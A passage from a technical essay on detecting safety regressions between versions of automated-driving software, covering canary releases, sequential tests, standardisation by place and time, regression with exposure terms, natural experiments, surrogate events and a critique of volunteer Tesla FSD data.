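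If the risk has doubled, the sequential test raises an alarm after about 55 crashes on average, close to the 54 that the one-time test in the previous section needed. Some runs take much longer, and it takes roughly 80 crashes to have an 80% chance of an alarm. The sequential test does best when the regression is larger than expected. If the update has made crashes five times as frequent, the alarm comes after only about 18 crashes on average, and the developer can act without waiting for a fixed end date.

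The groups don't have to be the same size. If the new version drives a share *s* of the miles, a crash on it multiplies the score by 2/(1+*s*), and a crash on the old version multiplies it by 1/(1+*s*). As the rollout widens, the developer can use the value of *s* at the time of each crash, which avoids Simpson's paradox without excluding any cars from the analysis. The developer should calculate *s* separately for each city and week, since the new version may drive half the miles in one city and none in another.

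### What is different about cars

In a fleet that drives four million miles a week, a canary release to 5% of the cars covers 200,000 miles a week. At Waymo's crash rate, those cars would have an injury crash about once every seven or eight weeks. With a control group of the same size, the sequential test would take about two and a half years on average to detect a doubling of that rate. Using all the other cars as the control would cut that to roughly 16 months. Either way, the developer would have replaced the version long before the test finished.

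A canary can still catch a frequent fault. On 10 October 2025, Jeep owners began installing an update that could cut drive power while the car was moving. WardsAuto reported that by the next day, a Jeep representative was telling owners not to install it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) covers 24,238 Wrangler plug-in hybrids and notes over 200 complaints to the agency by 14 October, or about one per 120 vehicles. At that rate, a random canary of 1,200 vehicles would have produced about ten complaints in four days, and vehicle data would probably have revealed the fault sooner. Rolling back the update fixed the problem, according to The Drive's *Jeep issues emergency recall for OTA bricked Wrangler 4xes*. The recall report does not mention a staged release.

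Robotaxi companies can update any car they own, but carmakers often begin with owners who have asked for early access. These volunteers may be more attentive than average, or more willing to take risks, so comparing them with everyone else mixes the effect of the update with the effect of the driver. A carmaker can avoid this by giving the update to a random half of the volunteers and making the other half wait. The result will be valid for volunteers, but other drivers may respond to the update differently.

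Owners also decide when to install an update, and *Canary Release* lists this loss of control as a drawback for any software on users' own devices. Owners who install promptly are volunteers too, so they may differ from those who wait. The usual remedy is to compare everyone who was offered the update with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they installed it. This keeps the comparison fair but makes the measured effect smaller. If only 60% install the update, a doubling of risk will look like a 60% rise.

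The comparison assumes that the new version affects only the cars that run it, but both groups share the same roads. If an updated car brakes too sharply and a control car hits it from behind, the crash counts in both groups and the difference between them disappears. Updated cars that stall can also block control cars, or take up the time of remote staff who serve both groups. Google has a similar problem when a change to one program overloads another, so Davidovič and Beyer recommend comparing the programs on both sides of the connection.

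A developer could avoid most of this interference by updating whole cities at random, but it would then have very few units to compare. There are only ten ways to pick two cities out of five, so even if the update had no effect, the two updated cities would have the worst results one time in ten. The test can therefore never reach the usual 5% significance level. Alternatively, the developer could switch whole cities between versions from week to week, in random order. This provides more units but requires repeatedly reinstalling software that may be dangerous.

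Fleets often include several generations of computers and sensors, and a fault may affect only one. *Staged rollouts become safety evidence* (Sanghi, 2026) describes a common pattern in which an update works correctly but takes longer to process sensor data. On cars with less spare computing power, the software starts to drop data or restart, and these failures look random across the whole fleet. Drawing the canary at random within each hardware type puts every type in the test. But if a type makes up a tenth of the fleet, a 5% canary of that type includes only one in 200 of the fleet's cars.

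A canary can miss failures that occur only in rare situations. Suppose the cars meet a certain situation once every 100,000 miles, and the new version mishandles it one time in 20. A canary that drives 200,000 miles a week will meet it about four times in two weeks, with a 19% chance of at least one failure. After full release, the fleet will meet it about 40 times a week and mishandle it about twice. A canary run in July will also meet hardly any school buses, however large it is.

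In a small fleet, a random draw can easily produce two unlike groups. Liu, Mattos and colleagues (2021), in *Size matters?*, worked with a carmaker that had 28 test cars, all driven by employees as family cars. They split the cars at random many times, measured how much the groups differed in past use, and kept the most even split. After about 500 tries, further splits brought almost no improvement. The method balances only the features the developer has measured, so it gives less protection than a random draw from a large fleet.

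The software in that study managed energy use, which can be measured on every trip. The 28 cars made more than 13,000 trips in 20 weeks and covered 205,000 kilometres (about 127,000 miles). At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 0.5 injury crashes on average over that distance, so the study had plenty of data for comparing energy use but too little for comparing injury crash rates.

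A vehicle canary lasts for weeks, so conditions can change while it runs. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on canary releases mostly concerns software judged on user engagement or system performance, and has paid little attention to new AI models released while conditions are changing. A concurrent control keeps the comparison fair during the test, but a model that does well in October may still do badly in January. The developer may also have retrained the new model on unrepresentative data, such as data from a month of unusual roadworks.

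### When to widen the rollout

A canary may raise no alarm because it is too small to detect a regression. At Waymo's injury-crash rate, a 5% canary has an 87% chance of getting through its first week without an injury crash if the update left the risk unchanged, and a 76% chance if the update doubled it. A week without an injury crash is therefore very weak evidence that the update is safe. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about Uber's tests. They propose a separate rule for deciding when to move to the next stage, and compare three such rules.

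A *time-based* rule moves to the next stage on a fixed schedule unless an alarm sounds. It is easy to run, but it moves just as fast when the evidence is thin. A *power-based* rule sets the size of each stage so that the test will have enough data to detect a given regression by a given date. A *risk-based* rule starts from the harm that the developer is willing to risk. It expands the release as fast as it can while keeping the probability of exceeding that harm below a set limit:

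P(*N* × δ > *C*, given the data so far) ≤ *R*

Here *N* is the number of users who will have had the new version by the end of the next stage, δ is the extra harm per user, *C* is the most harm the developer will tolerate, and *R* is the accepted probability of exceeding *C*.

Zhao and colleagues tested the rules on data from an Uber rollout, adding an artificial regression that averaged 5%. The risk-based rule detected it after 44 hours on average, compared with 58 for a slow fixed schedule. When they added no regression, the risk-based rule reached full release in 52 hours and the slow schedule in 67. Both exceeded the harm limit in 12% of runs, slightly above the 10% target, while a faster fixed schedule exceeded it in 22%. On simulated data, the slow schedule was the safest, exceeding the limit in 5% of runs compared with 10% for the risk-based rule. The risk-based rule is designed to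 use all the risk the developer allows, so the developer has to set a limit it can accept reaching.

That limit is much harder to work with when the harm is a crash. Suppose a robotaxi developer accepts a 10% chance of causing more than one extra injury crash. Its best guess is that the update doesn't change the crash rate, with a standard deviation of 0.2 crashes per million miles. The update then has a 10% chance of adding more than 0.26 crashes per million miles, so under the rule the developer can drive the new version about 3.9 million miles.

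If crashes over those miles occur at the old rate of 0.67 per million, the standard deviation falls only to 0.18 and the total allowance rises to 4.3 million miles, so the rollout almost stalls. Halving the original uncertainty would take about 50 million miles, which the rule doesn't allow. To expand further, the developer must accept more risk or find evidence that accumulates faster than injury crashes.

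Waymo's mileage cap for each release similarly limits exposure. Favarò and colleagues add that a plan written in advance governs how each release spreads through the fleet and each city, and that Waymo's Safety Board approves the plan along with the release. Waymo adds extra monitoring in the early stages to check whether the cars perform as the pre-release tests predicted. This check compares the cars with a prediction rather than with a randomised control group, so if crashes exceed the prediction, the cause could be the new software, a change in the roads or a poor prediction. A concurrent control would help to distinguish these causes.

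Bhattacharjee and Shi come closer to the experimental design. They recommend updating a representative group of cars first and using automated monitors to check for statistically significant differences between cars with and without the update. They also suggest switching on large driving models gradually by city, weather or time of day. A fair comparison would then use only miles the old version drove in those same conditions.

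Sanghi, an engineer at the industrial vehicle company Cyngn, describes the "health gates" that a release must pass before it reaches more cars. Each gate has measures, thresholds and an observation period. For example, 95% of processing cycles might have to finish within their time limit, and restarts might have to stay at their usual rate. The rollout pauses if the release misses a threshold. These measures produce data within hours, so a small canary group can test them properly. They show whether the computer is keeping up, but a car can process everything on time and still make a dangerous decision.

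None of these three accounts gives the results of a randomised comparison between two versions of driving software. Such experiments were still uncommon in the car industry in 2021, according to *An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software* (2021). Companies may have run them since without publishing the results.

### Exposing the public

A canary release on public roads exposes people to software whose risks the developer doesn't fully know. A Netflix experiment may make viewers wait longer for a film, but a vehicle experiment could kill someone. Owners who sign up for early access can consent to that risk for themselves, but not for pedestrians, who could also be killed.

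A staged rollout limits the harm from a bad update, since the alternative is usually to release it to the whole fleet at once. If an update doubles Waymo's injury-crash rate, a week on the whole fleet would cause about 2.7 extra injury crashes, while a week on 5% of it would cause about 0.13. This argument assumes that the software was ready for release anyway. It is much weaker if the developer uses the staged rollout as a substitute for testing and sends out software that it would not have risked releasing to the whole fleet.

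China restricted this practice in April 2025, when its industry ministry told carmakers at a meeting that they could no longer test and improve driver assistance through remote updates to customers' cars without approval, according to Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). Carmakers must first test an update enough to show that it is reliable. The meeting came weeks after a crash killed three people in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been in an assisted driving mode just before the collision, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025).

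*China clamps down on autonomous driving features and use* (2025) reports that the approval requirement covers public tests "with thousands or tens of thousands of users", and that it ended Xiaomi's use of a 1,000-strong "experience team" to test new features. Officials also said that carmakers should not hold test events with customers before a product is final, according to a person quoted in Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*. Such a rule still allows a staged release of finished, approved software, but it can slow small corrections. Carmakers may respond by combining many changes into one large update, which makes a regression harder to trace.

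A control group raises an ethical problem when an update fixes a known danger, because the cars kept on the old version remain dangerous for the sake of the experiment. A developer would rightly refuse to hold back an urgent fix for months. But a large fleet takes days or weeks to update anyway. If the developer randomises the order in which cars receive the fix, it can compare updated cars with those still waiting over the same short period, without slowing the overall rollout.

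## Comparing versions in ordinary service

When nobody has randomised an update, analysts have to compare the versions using crashes and miles from ordinary service. The two versions will usually have driven in different places and seasons, and in private cars often with different drivers. Analysts can adjust for recorded differences, and some study designs also remove unrecorded ones. All of these methods require the distance each version drove, which almost nobody outside the companies knows.

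### How a safer version can look worse

Suppose a fleet's old version has one crash per million miles on easy roads and four on hard ones. It drives nine million easy miles and one million hard miles, so on average it has 13 crashes, or 1.3 per million miles.

The new version is 20% safer on both kinds of road, with 0.8 crashes per million easy miles and 3.2 per million hard ones. But the company has expanded into a difficult district, so the new version drives four million easy miles and six million hard ones. On average it has 22.4 crashes, or 2.24 per million miles, compared with 1.3 for the old version. The crude rate ratio is therefore about 1.7, which makes the safer version look about 70% more dangerous.

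To remove the effect of the roads, the analyst works out how many crashes the old version would have had on the new version's miles. The old version had one crash per million easy miles and four per million hard miles, so it would have had 28 crashes over the new version's four million easy miles and six million hard miles. The new version had 22.4, so the correct ratio is 22.4/28, or 0.8.

The adjusted ratio is less precise than the crude one because the old version's rate on hard roads is based on only four crashes. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 1.8. An analyst could conclude from these data that the crude ratio was misleading, but not that the new version was safer.

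### Standardising by place and time

Statisticians call this calculation standardisation. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, used it to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. They divided each county into cells averaging 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each cell, λₛ, from 2022 police records and traffic counts. They then averaged those rates, weighting each cell by the miles that Waymo drove there, mₛ:

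expected rate = Σ(mₛ × λₛ) / Σmₛ

The result is the crash rate that human drivers would have had if they had spread their driving across the county as Waymo did.

In San Francisco, the expected human crash rate for the miles Waymo drove rose as the service grew. Waymo drove its first 100,000 driverless miles there, up to January 2023, mostly in and around the Sunset neighbourhood, and the expected rate for those miles was below the county average. The service then spread to the busier north-east. Over all of Waymo's San Francisco miles up to June 2024, the expected rate was 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, 38% above the county average of 5.86.

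Changes in where cars drive also distort comparisons of hardware. Waymo's Chrysler Pacificas drove 909,000 miles around Phoenix, all in the suburb of Chandler, before the company retired them in May 2023. The Jaguars that replaced them also served downtown Phoenix and Scottsdale. Human drivers would be expected to crash 1% more often than the county average where the Pacificas drove and 14% more often where the Jaguars drove, so a comparison that ignored location would have put the newer cars at a disadvantage of about 13%.

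Time of day mattered less. Waymo drove about 40% of its San Francisco miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24% for all traffic, and crash rates are higher in those hours. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the expected rate of police-reported crashes by 7%. Chen and colleagues could not adjust for place and time together because the traffic counts for individual roads did not record the hour. They also had no figures for human driving in severe weather.

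To compare two versions of the same software, the analyst can replace the human rates in the formula with the old version's rates. But most cells will have had no crashes on the old version, and that is weak evidence of how dangerous those cells are. The analyst can merge cells, although Chen and colleagues warn that coarse cells hide differences between the streets inside them and tend to move the adjusted rate towards the unadjusted one.

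Another option is to still use human crash rates to measure how difficult each place is, and divide each version's crashes by the number human drivers would have had on the same miles. This works only if harder places raise the software's crash rate in the same proportion as the human rate. In the example above, the software crashed four times as often on hard roads as on easy ones. If human drivers crash only twice as often there, the adjustment is too weak, and the safer version still looks about 18% worse.

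No adjustment can make up for the missing data in places where the old version never drove. If the new version is the first to drive in Denver, the analyst has to leave Denver out or assume that the old version would have done as well there as it did somewhere similar.

A single adjusted ratio can also be misleading when an update helps on some roads and hurts on others. Suppose the new version is 40% safer on easy roads and 20% more dangerous on hard ones. It would have 22% fewer crashes than the old version on the old version's mix of roads, but it has 11% more on its own mix. Both figures are correct, so the analyst should report the ratio for each kind of road as well as the total.

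### Regression with an exposure term

Standardisation becomes unwieldy with more than a few conditions. Ten districts, four times of day and two kinds of weather make 80 cells, most of them empty. A Poisson regression needs less data because it estimates one effect for each condition instead of one rate for each cell:

log(expected crashes) = log(miles) + a + b × (hard road) + c × (rain) + g × (new version)

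The log(miles) part is the exposure term. It has no coefficient to estimate, so doubling the miles always doubles the expected crashes. The adjusted rate ratio is e^g. In the example above, g is about −0.22 and e^g is 0.8.

The equation assumes that each condition multiplies the crash rate by the same factor everywhere, so if rain doubles the risk on easy roads, it also doubles the risk on hard ones. The analyst can relax this assumption by adding terms for combinations of conditions, but each added term requires more data. If the company also changed something that nobody recorded, such as how often remote staff step in, the regression's estimate of the update's effect will include the effect of that change.

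Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, fitted a model of this type to public data on 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The model has separate effects for the city, the software version and the combination of the two. The crash reports contained only three distinct version labels.

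Jang had to estimate the miles from the running totals Waymo publishes. Interpolating between them gave about 116 million miles for the period, which Jang divided among the cities according to each one's share of Waymo's mileage to date. That gives Austin 10.2 crashes per million miles and Phoenix 2.9. But Austin's service is newer, so its share of recent miles was probably larger than its share of the lifetime total, and its true crash rate was probably lower than this estimate.

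The version effects are much less reliable because, without mileage by version, the model cannot distinguish a dangerous version from a widely used one. Taken literally, its estimates imply that cars with the most common label crashed about 14 times as often as cars with the previous version of the same system. A far more likely explanation is that cars with the most common label drove most of the miles.

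Jang built the model to help insurers set prices in new cities, so it pulls estimates based on few crashes towards the overall average. This is sensible for an insurer, but it can hide a drop in safety in a new release, just as pooling new miles with the old record can.

### Each vehicle as its own control

An analyst can also compare each car with itself before and after the update. This removes the effect of anything about the car and its owner that stays the same, even if nobody measured it. If a car drove 60% of its miles on the new version and the update changed nothing, each of its crashes had a 60% chance of happening on the new version. The analyst adds up these chances across all crashes to get the expected number on the new version, then checks whether the actual number is higher.

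The method is most useful for private cars, because some owners are much more careful than others. It is less useful for robotaxis, which mostly share the same software and dispatchers. It does not correct for anything that changes over time, such as the season or an owner's growing trust in the system.

The best-known comparison of this kind was flawed because mileage data were missing. In January 2017, NHTSA reported that the rate of airbag crashes in Teslas had dropped by almost 40% after the cars got Autosteer, a feature that keeps the car in its lane. Some cars had left the factory with Autosteer and others had received it in an over-the-air update. Quality Control Systems Corp. repeated the analysis in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) and found that NHTSA had used mileage for only 14,791 of the 43,781 cars, according to Autocar,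 and that this had inflated the crash rate before Autosteer.

Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 5,000 miles before an update and have five crashes in total, or one per million miles. If the mileage is missing for half the cars and the analyst counts it as zero, the five crashes are divided by only 2.5 million miles, and the rate doubles. If the records after the update are complete, an update that had no effect on safety will seem to have halved the crash rate.

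Among Teslas with full mileage records both before and after Autosteer, the crash rate rose by 59%, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*. Autocar Professional's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report* gives the rates as 0.76 airbag crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 1.21 after.

The 59% figure is strong evidence against NHTSA's claim but weak evidence that Autosteer was dangerous. Airbag crashes often write cars off, and a car written off before it got Autosteer would not be in this group because it has no mileage afterwards. Leaving out those cars would make the crash rate before the update look lower than it was. The data also recorded only whether a car had Autosteer, not whether the driver was using it at the time of the crash.

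### Rollout dates as a natural experiment

If an update reaches some cities weeks before others, the late cities can act as a control group even though nobody planned an experiment. Suppose City A gets an update in March and City B gets it in November. Between the winter and the following summer, City A's crash rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9 per million miles, a ratio of 1.5. Over the same months, City B's cars are still running the old version, and their crash rate rises from 1.0 to 1.2, a ratio of 1.2. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the analyst estimates that the update raised the crash rate by 25%. This method is called difference-in-differences.

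City A can be permanently safer than City B without biasing the result, but the method assumes that both rates would have changed by the same proportion without the update. The analyst can test this by pretending the update arrived earlier, say the previous autumn, and checking that the method finds no effect. Even if the two cities had followed the same trend for a year, though, one could have dug up its main roads in the month the update arrived, which would bias the result.

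The reason some cities got the update first greatly affects how far a comparison between cities can be trusted. A paperwork delay in one city has little to do with how dangerous its roads are becoming. But if a developer starts where it trusts the software most, or rushes a fix to the city with the most incidents, the order depends on risk. The city with the most incidents may have had so many partly by chance, and the number would then have fallen anyway, but the fix will get credit for the drop.

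The method also needs a lot of data because it compares four crash counts instead of two, and each has its own random error. Detecting a doubling of risk takes about four times as many crashes as it would with a simple comparison. A fleet with Waymo's crash rate that drives four million miles a week would need well over a year of injury-crash data, and half the fleet would have to stay on the old version for about eight months of that time.

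### Using crashes in place of miles

When nobody knows the mileage, analysts sometimes substitute a count of crashes that the technology should not affect, assuming that those crashes rise and fall with the amount of driving. This method is called induced exposure. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists, which used the number of times that other cars hit the studied cars from behind. A later analysis with real mileage found that cars with automatic braking may be hit from behind slightly less often, which casts doubt on even that choice.

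Scanlon and colleagues consider the method a poor fit for automated driving systems. Automatic braking acts in a few situations, but an automated driving system does all the driving, so it can affect every type of crash. For example, when other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind, the crashes happen in noticeably different ways from rear-end crashes into human-driven cars.

The same problem arises when comparing versions. Suppose a fleet drives the same distance on the old and new versions, but the new one brakes more gently. Crashes while turning stay at 30, while crashes in which other drivers hit the fleet's cars from behind fall from 60 to 40. Turning is as safe as before, and the update has prevented 20 crashes. But if rear-end hits are used as a stand-in for miles, the ratio of turning crashes to exposure rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which makes turning seem 50% more dangerous.

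Outsiders can still compare the mix of crash types without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the share of crashes that each type makes up for driverless cars and human drivers between 2021 and 2024. A type's share depends on how its rate changes relative to the total, so the share can rise even when the rate falls. For example, if an update halves the total crash rate but cuts the rate of construction-zone crashes by only 20%, their share rises by 60%, although construction zones have become safer. Investigators can use a change in the mix to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the risk has gone up.

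### Choosing the reporting window

An analyst also has to decide which miles to count. Scanlon and colleagues compare several "reporting windows", and the choice of window can determine whether a regression shows up. Suppose a fleet's injury-crash rate is steady until a release doubles it. The fleet drives 24 million miles on that release before the next one replaces it, bringing its total to 271 million miles. The table shows how large the rise would look in each window.

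| Window | Apparent rise in the crash rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The single version | 100% | Often too few miles for a test |
| Fixed block of 50 million miles | 48%, or 24% in each of two blocks if the release straddles them evenly | Mixes several releases |
| Rolling window of the last 50 million miles | 48% at its peak | Mixes several releases, and successive windows share most of their data |
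| All time | 9% | Responds less and less as the record grows |

At Waymo's injury-crash rate, the bad release adds 16 crashes to the all-time record, for a total of about 198. A total of that size typically varies by about 14 by chance, so the regression would be almost undetectable. An all-time rate is useful for judging whether a company's cars have been safer than human drivers overall, but it might change little after the company releases a much worse version.

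A study that compares robotaxis with human drivers may have to end its window where the human data end, because police crash databases often come out more than a year late. A comparison between two versions doesn't have this limit unless it uses human crash rates to adjust for difficulty.

Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, advise analysts to choose the window before seeing the results, just as a developer should choose a canary's metrics in advance. They also recommend reporting more than one window, which makes it harder to publish only the most flattering one.

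### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) includes many of these precautions in its fifteen recommendations for studies of automated vehicles' crash records. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. A group from robotaxi companies, insurers and universities wrote the checklist mainly for comparisons with human drivers, but several items apply directly to comparisons between versions.

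A fair comparison counts the same kinds of events for both versions. In a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, 48% of the crashes changed the car's speed by less than one mile per hour. If a new version is better at noticing such light contacts, or the company changes its rule for reporting them, the number of crashes could change greatly while the risk stays the same. Counting only crashes above a certain force, or only those that set off an airbag, avoids much of this problem.

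Tow-away crashes have a similar weakness. An automated car may need a tow after a minor bump that damages a sensor. A new generation of cars with more exposed sensors could therefore have more tow-aways without being more dangerous.

Researchers who follow the checklist also describe each group's driving in a table, including places, road types and times of day, so that readers can see how the groups differ before any adjustment. In the example at the start of this section, the table would have shown 10% hard miles for one group and 60% for the other, and readers would have had reason not to trust the crude ratio.

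Where some bias remains, the checklist recommends either testing how much the result depends on doubtful choices or choosing the option that makes the automated car look less safe. In a comparison of versions, the equivalent of the second approach is to resolve doubtful cases against the new version. This will cause more false alarms, but an analyst who resolves them in the new version's favor could miss a real regression by explaining away individual crashes.

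### What public US records contain

The crash reports that robotaxi companies must file under NHTSA's standing general order omit mileage but name the driving system's version. These version labels can be very broad. Jang's three labels cover about ten months of driving, so if Waymo updates its cars every few weeks, at least one label must cover several releases.

Since late 2024, Waymo has voluntarily published its mileage in small map cells, along with extra details about each crash. Researchers can use these data to adjust for location, but not to calculate a crash rate for each software version. Waymo could make that possible by adding a column for software version to the mileage file.

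Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, explain that companies testing automated cars in California had to report crashes, mileage and disengagements (moments when the system hands over control or a human takes it) to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Once a company moved from testing to commercial service, it had to report only crashes, so the mileage reports stopped just as the number of miles began to grow quickly. The state's Public Utilities Commission filled part of this gap by collecting quarterly mileage from robotaxi services, but Chen and Shladover list no breakdown by software version among its data.

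Manufacturers are the main public source of crash rates for driver assistance. Tesla published quarterly figures for miles driven between crashes, with and without its Autopilot system. In January 2023, it revised the earlier figures, citing double counting and crashes that did not meet its threshold. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that the revision raised the Autopilot crash rate by 12.7% for one quarter and lowered it by 10.8% for another. A real regression of 10% would be indistinguishable from corrections of that size. Goodall also notes that each quarter mixes different software versions in a changing fleet, and that until November 2022 drivers used Autopilot almost entirely on freeways. Once they began to use it more in cities, the crash rate could rise without any change in the software.

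These records would not be enough even with mileage added. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that companies collect such data to meet reporting rules, and that people then use the data to make stronger claims than it supports. To compare versions properly, an outsider would need miles by version, place, road type and time of day, and the same details for every crash.

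### Volunteers' records of Tesla's updates

Because there is so little official data, Tesla owners have been collecting their own. On the FSD Community Tracker website, volunteers log their drives with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most advanced driver assistance, and record when they had to take over. A critical disengagement is a takeover the driver considered necessary for safety. The tracker shows what can go wrong when analysts compare versions using volunteers' data, though how well such takeovers predict crashes is a separate problem.

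In late 2025, the tracker's figure for miles between critical disengagements fell from 9,263 on version 14.1 to 1,642 on version 14.2. Roth analysed the tracker's data on a personal blog in June 2026 and concluded that this drop was an artefact of thin early data and a wider rollout, but that a later build, 14.3.2, really had become worse. The blog includes the code and data, so readers can check both claims. The percentages below are for volunteers who had logged at least 50 miles.

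| Version | Miles per critical disengagement | Drives with a critical disengagement | Drives with any disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | 444 | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 0.2% | 15.9% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 1.1% | 16.9% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 1.0% | 35.5% |

The share of drives with a critical disengagement rose from 0.2% in 14.1 to 1.1% in 14.2. This more than fivefold increase closely matches the fall in miles, so the recorded rate went up by both measures. Among all volunteers, including those with fewer than 50 miles, the share rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. Roth's first argument is that the share of drives without a critical disengagement "barely moves", but its fall from 99.8% to 98.9% reflects the same fivefold increase.

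The second argument is that the figure for 14.1 had a very wide margin of error. But the margin in Roth's own code runs from 9,138 to 9,388 miles, or about 1.4% either way, which is far too narrow to be right. For an ordinary count of rare events, a margin that narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements and nearly 200 million miles of logged driving. The early data may well have been thin, as Roth says, but this margin of error can't confirm it.

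The evidence that the drivers changed is better. According to Roth, version 14.1 went only to people with early access, while 14.2 came with a free trial for a large part of Tesla's North American fleet. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) v14 Trial* confirms that the trial required version 14.2 or later. Early-access drivers are volunteers, so they may differ from ordinary owners.

Roth tried to rule this out by excluding volunteers with fewer than 50 miles, and found that the percentages changed by at most half a point. But half a point is large compared with the rates involved, and the exclusion made the rise between 14.1 and 14.2 bigger. This is evidence against the idea that complete beginners caused the collapse. It is weak evidence about the difference between early-access drivers and ordinary owners, because an ordinary owner can pass 50 miles in a couple of days.

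Comparing each driver's own results across versions would have been a better test. Roth found data for 387 volunteers, but only 17 had usable figures for both version 13 and version 14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and 12 of the 17 improved or stayed the same. If the versions were equally good, at least 12 of 17 drivers would improve by chance about 7% of the time.

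This test also combines all the releases of version 14, so it can't show whether 14.2 was worse than 14.1. According to Roth, the 17 drivers are an unusual group, because the figures were usable only for people who had at least one critical disengagement on each version. Roth points out that this leaves out drivers whose problems disappeared on version 14. It also leaves out drivers who had no critical disengagements on version 13 and several on version 14, who would be the best evidence of a regression.

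Roth's claim that the collapse was not a software regression is therefore unproven. The change of drivers is a good reason to doubt that the software became five times worse, but the data can't rule out a smaller regression.

The claim that 14.3.2 regressed rests on the last column of the table. The share of drives with any disengagement doubled on version 14.3, and Roth traces the increase to 14.3.2 alone. Owners also complained of navigation errors and sudden braking for no reason. Critical disengagements did not rise, so if the build was worse, it was mainly in ways that drivers did not consider dangerous.

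However, the same build changed how drivers reported takeovers. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'*, from 14.3.2 onwards a prompt stayed on the car's screen after every takeover until the driver gave a reason. The answers went to Tesla, not the tracker, but drivers who have just had to explain a minor takeover may be more likely to log it in the tracker too. Some of the increase could therefore come from better records.

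Roth attributes the regression to a rewrite of the compiler, the program that turns Tesla's models into instructions for the car's computer, but the rewrite can't on its own explain a fault that appeared only in 14.3.2. It arrived with the first release of 14.3, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*.

However, Roth reports that the figures recovered in the next build, 14.3.3. If the prompt was still there, better record-keeping can't explain the whole rise and fall. A real but mostly minor regression in 14.3.2 is plausible. To confirm it, an analyst would need the same drivers' records on 14.3, 14.3.2 and 14.3.3, on similar roads, and a way to check that they logged takeovers consistently.

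## Near misses, simulation and replay in place of crashes

Developers can detect a change in risk much sooner by counting events that are more common than crashes, such as near misses or hard braking. They can also test a new version before anyone rides in it by replaying recorded drives or simulating traffic. But these substitutes can become misleading if an update changes how they relate to real harm.

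At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, detecting a doubling takes about 27 million miles per version. For an event 100 times as common, it takes about 270,000 miles. In a fleet that drives four million miles a week, a canary release to 5% of the cars would cover those 270,000 miles in about ten days, compared with more than two and a half years to cover the distance needed for injury crashes. The reduction in miles is usually smaller in practice because frequent events tend to cluster, as when a car brakes hard several times in one traffic jam.

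### When a substitute works

Researchers call an event that stands in for crashes a surrogate event. The crash rate equals the surrogate rate multiplied by the number of crashes per surrogate event. If an update leaves the number of crashes per surrogate event unchanged, both rates change by the same factor. Otherwise, the surrogate rate can fall while the crash rate rises, or the reverse.

Suppose the old version brakes hard 100 times and crashes once per million miles. The new version brakes earlier and harder, so over the same distance it brakes hard 150 times and has 0.7 crashes. The rate ratio is 1.5 for hard braking and 0.7 for crashes. A developer who counts only hard braking will roll back a version that prevents 30% of crashes, and collecting more of the same data will only make the developer more confident that the new version is less safe.

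The opposite error is more dangerous. A version that sometimes fails to see pedestrians won't brake for the ones it misses. If it misses three of the 100 hazards per million miles that used to make the car brake hard, hard braking falls by 3%, while crashes could rise from one to as many as four.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights. In 9,661 of them, the car was given false information about its surroundings. Five kinds of error, including missed vehicles and delayed information, significantly raised the odds of a collision. Another, called linear drift, made the car pass significantly closer to other vehicles without a significant rise in collisions. A small rise is still possible, but judging by distance alone would have exaggerated the danger.

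One way to examine the link is to break it into steps. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe a formula from ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of driving functions:

rate of harm = rate of the dangerous behaviour × P(someone is exposed) × P(nobody can avoid the outcome) × P(the outcome is severe)

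Suppose a car brakes for no reason ten times per million miles. Another car is close behind 20% of the time, its driver fails to stop in 5% of those cases, and 10% of the resulting crashes injure someone. That makes 0.01 injury crashes per million miles. An update that makes the false braking harsher could leave the count at ten but double the share of following drivers who can't stop, which would double the rate of injury crashes. Betschinske and colleagues note that these probabilities can depend on the system, especially when it drives continuously and so affects which situations it gets into.

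### Time to collision and other conflict measures

Time to collision is the time left before two road users would collide if both kept their current path and speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, traces the two measures to work from 1972 and 1984.

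Researchers often count a time to collision below 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict. But *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that many such events end safely and that there is no agreed threshold for danger, except at very low values. It concludes that measures like this one are reliable for ranking events by severity, but not for estimating absolute risk.

The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison between versions. A new version might have 20% fewer conflicts below two seconds and 20% more below one second. The developer should check whether the most severe conflicts moved in the same direction as the rest.

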